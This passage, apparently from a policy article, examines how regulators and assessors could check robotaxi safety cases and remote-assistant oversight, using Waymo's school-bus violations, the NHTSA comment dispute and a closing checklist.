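No row in the table supports all five claims. A company that presents millions of simulated school bus encounters may have good evidence that its cars request help when they should, but no evidence that the person at the remote centre will notice the stop arm. High accuracy on planted questions can show that remote staff notice it, but not that the cars request help when they should.

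Simulators also need to be validated. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria under the new rules, and a proposal of June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the school bus, engineers could run 200 encounters on a track and then reproduce each one in the simulator. If the results agree in 196 cases, engineers should look most closely at the other four, because a simulator that, for example, draws red lamps too brightly in low sun might be wrong in the scenes that matter.

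A less obvious weakness of planted questions is that they may make assistants more careful than usual. An assistant may see an active signal once in 100 bus questions in ordinary work, but every few minutes in a test period with thousands of planted hazards. If so, the measured accuracy applies to the test period and not to the months after it. The company can avoid this by permanently planting hazards at the same rate, so that test and service conditions are the same. It should also retire scenes before assistants begin to recognise them.

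There is little public evidence on assistants' accuracy. Neither Waymo's audit summary nor the NTSB's account of the January incident gives an error rate. A useful study would report wrong "pass" answers on scenes with active signals, along with the number of scenes, assistants and shifts. An assessor should ask each company for those figures and not accept a certification pass rate instead, because an assistant can pass a training course and still miss a rare signal at the end of a shift.

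### What crashes and single mistakes show

A low crash rate is good news, but it is weak evidence that oversight works. The hypothetical fleet described earlier, with five wrong actions a week and one crash for every 1,000 of them, would have a 77% chance of going a year without such a crash. With twice as many wrong actions, the chance would still be 59%, so a year without a crash hardly distinguishes the two fleets.

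Crashes may also be rare for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The ADS may brake for the child after a wrong "pass", or the child may not have stepped out yet. Crash counts without mileage are even weaker evidence, so the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants companies to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged and to state whether remote assistance was in use during each incident.

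A reader of Koopman's article fairly objected that if robotaxis are much safer overall and worse only in a few rare situations, accepting that trade-off may save many lives. That could be a good reason to let the service continue, but it isn't evidence that oversight works around school buses. A company that relies on overall safety should say so, and not present its remote centre as the safeguard for children there.

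Crashes can also make oversight look worse than it is. The collision in Santa Monica happened faster than any remote assistant could have acted, so it is not evidence that assistants give poor answers.

One wrong answer doesn't prove that oversight fails, either. Even if assistants make only one error in 10,000 hazardous questions, a centre that answers 10,000 of them in a year has a 63% chance of making at least one. The January exchange can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the vehicle doesn't always catch a wrong answer. The company has to fix that however accurate its assistants are on average. A second wrong answer with the same cause would be much stronger evidence than the first, because it would suggest that the remedy had not worked.

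### Who should check the safety case

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft Global Technical Regulation, and the responses clarified the American dispute over safety cases. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both see value in a structured safety case, and both complain that there is no objective measure of a "competent and careful human driver". They disagree about who should check the manufacturer's case and when.

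Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess safety cases independently. Otherwise, it argues, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough for public roads. It also says a safety case must not excuse a company from meeting federal safety standards.

The Alliance opposes review before deployment. It argues that such review amounts to type approval, that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical infrastructure for this, and that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. The draft gives no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal, so a review could delay technology that would save lives. The Alliance prefers document reviews and audits, and wants NHTSA to put most of its effort into monitoring and enforcement after deployment. If an independent reviewer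 is required, it wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff, provided those staff are organisationally separate from the developers.

The point about legal authority is strong, and only Congress can resolve it. The point about capacity is weaker, because an agency that can't assess a safety case before deployment will also struggle to audit one afterwards. The Alliance has a better practical argument, which is that courts could treat a company's internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. Engineers who expect that may list fewer ways their claims could fail, which would weaken the most useful part of the document. Some legal protection for candid analysis would be worthwhile if it did not cover the facts of an illegal pass.

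The school-bus cases show a drawback of relying on enforcement after deployment, since cars kept passing stopped buses after Waymo had installed its remedy. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600 and so has a stake in safety cases, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside a company can trust its next announcement that a problem is solved. An independent check of the November 2025 software might not have found the remaining failures, but it would have given the school district better evidence than the company's word.

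He also suggests federal tests of how automated vehicles behave at school buses, red lights, crossings and similar places. He concedes that a road test can't prove a vehicle safe, but it would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a vehicle that had passed broke the same rule in traffic. The public seems receptive. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

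This proposal may help resolve part of the dispute. The Alliance says a federal standard must be objective and repeatable, and a test of whether a car stops for a dummy bus with flashing lights is both. In one run, the remote centre could deliberately give the car a wrong answer. But a track test can't measure the accuracy of hundreds of remote assistants over a year, so that still needs a safety case and somebody to check it. A company's own separate reviewers can check the documents and calculations, but an outsider should choose the hidden test scenes, because the company loses revenue if the result keeps its cars off the streets.

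### An assessor's checklist

| Question | What to look for | Reason to withhold acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | A rate per hazardous question or per encounter, for a named place and version | "Never", or a rate per mile that hides how few school buses the cars met |
| How does the company find requests that the car failed to send? | Bus cameras or another source outside the car | It searches only for buses that the ADS recognised |
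| Can an assistant see enough to answer? | The recorded picture, with its age and the full replay | The log holds only the question and answer |
| How large was the test of assistants? | The number of hazardous questions and of different scenes | One accuracy figure for all types of question |
| How many errors do reviewers miss? | Results from known errors placed in their work | The company assumes they find every error |
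| Do errors share a shift, tool or scene? | Separate results for each, with a correction for grouping | The company treats repeated views of a few scenes as independent |
| Does the car stay put after a wrong "pass"? | Track runs with clear and partly hidden signals | Tests used only correct answers |
| Which safeguards does the argument treat as independent? | Tests in the conditions where both might fail | Failure rates multiplied without such tests |
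| Which versions produced the evidence? | Software, console, wording and staffing for each result | Old results pooled with new ones without an analysis of the change |
| Has the assessor seen every attempt? | A test plan dated before the first run, and all results | The company reports only the final, successful test |
| What would make the company withdraw the claim? | Named events, and a named person who can restrict service | Every failure leads only to another software update |

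The assessor should inspect some raw records for each row, without telling the company in advance which ones, rather than rely on the company's summary. If the car sometimes fails to ask an assistant, or moves when an assistant wrongly answers "pass" even though the car's sensors detect the bus's active signals, it should not drive without a safety driver where it may meet a loading school bus. If the only problem is that the sample is too small, the company could run a limited service while its assistants answer the remaining test questions. That service could either stay away from school stops or have the cars wait for every school bus to leave.
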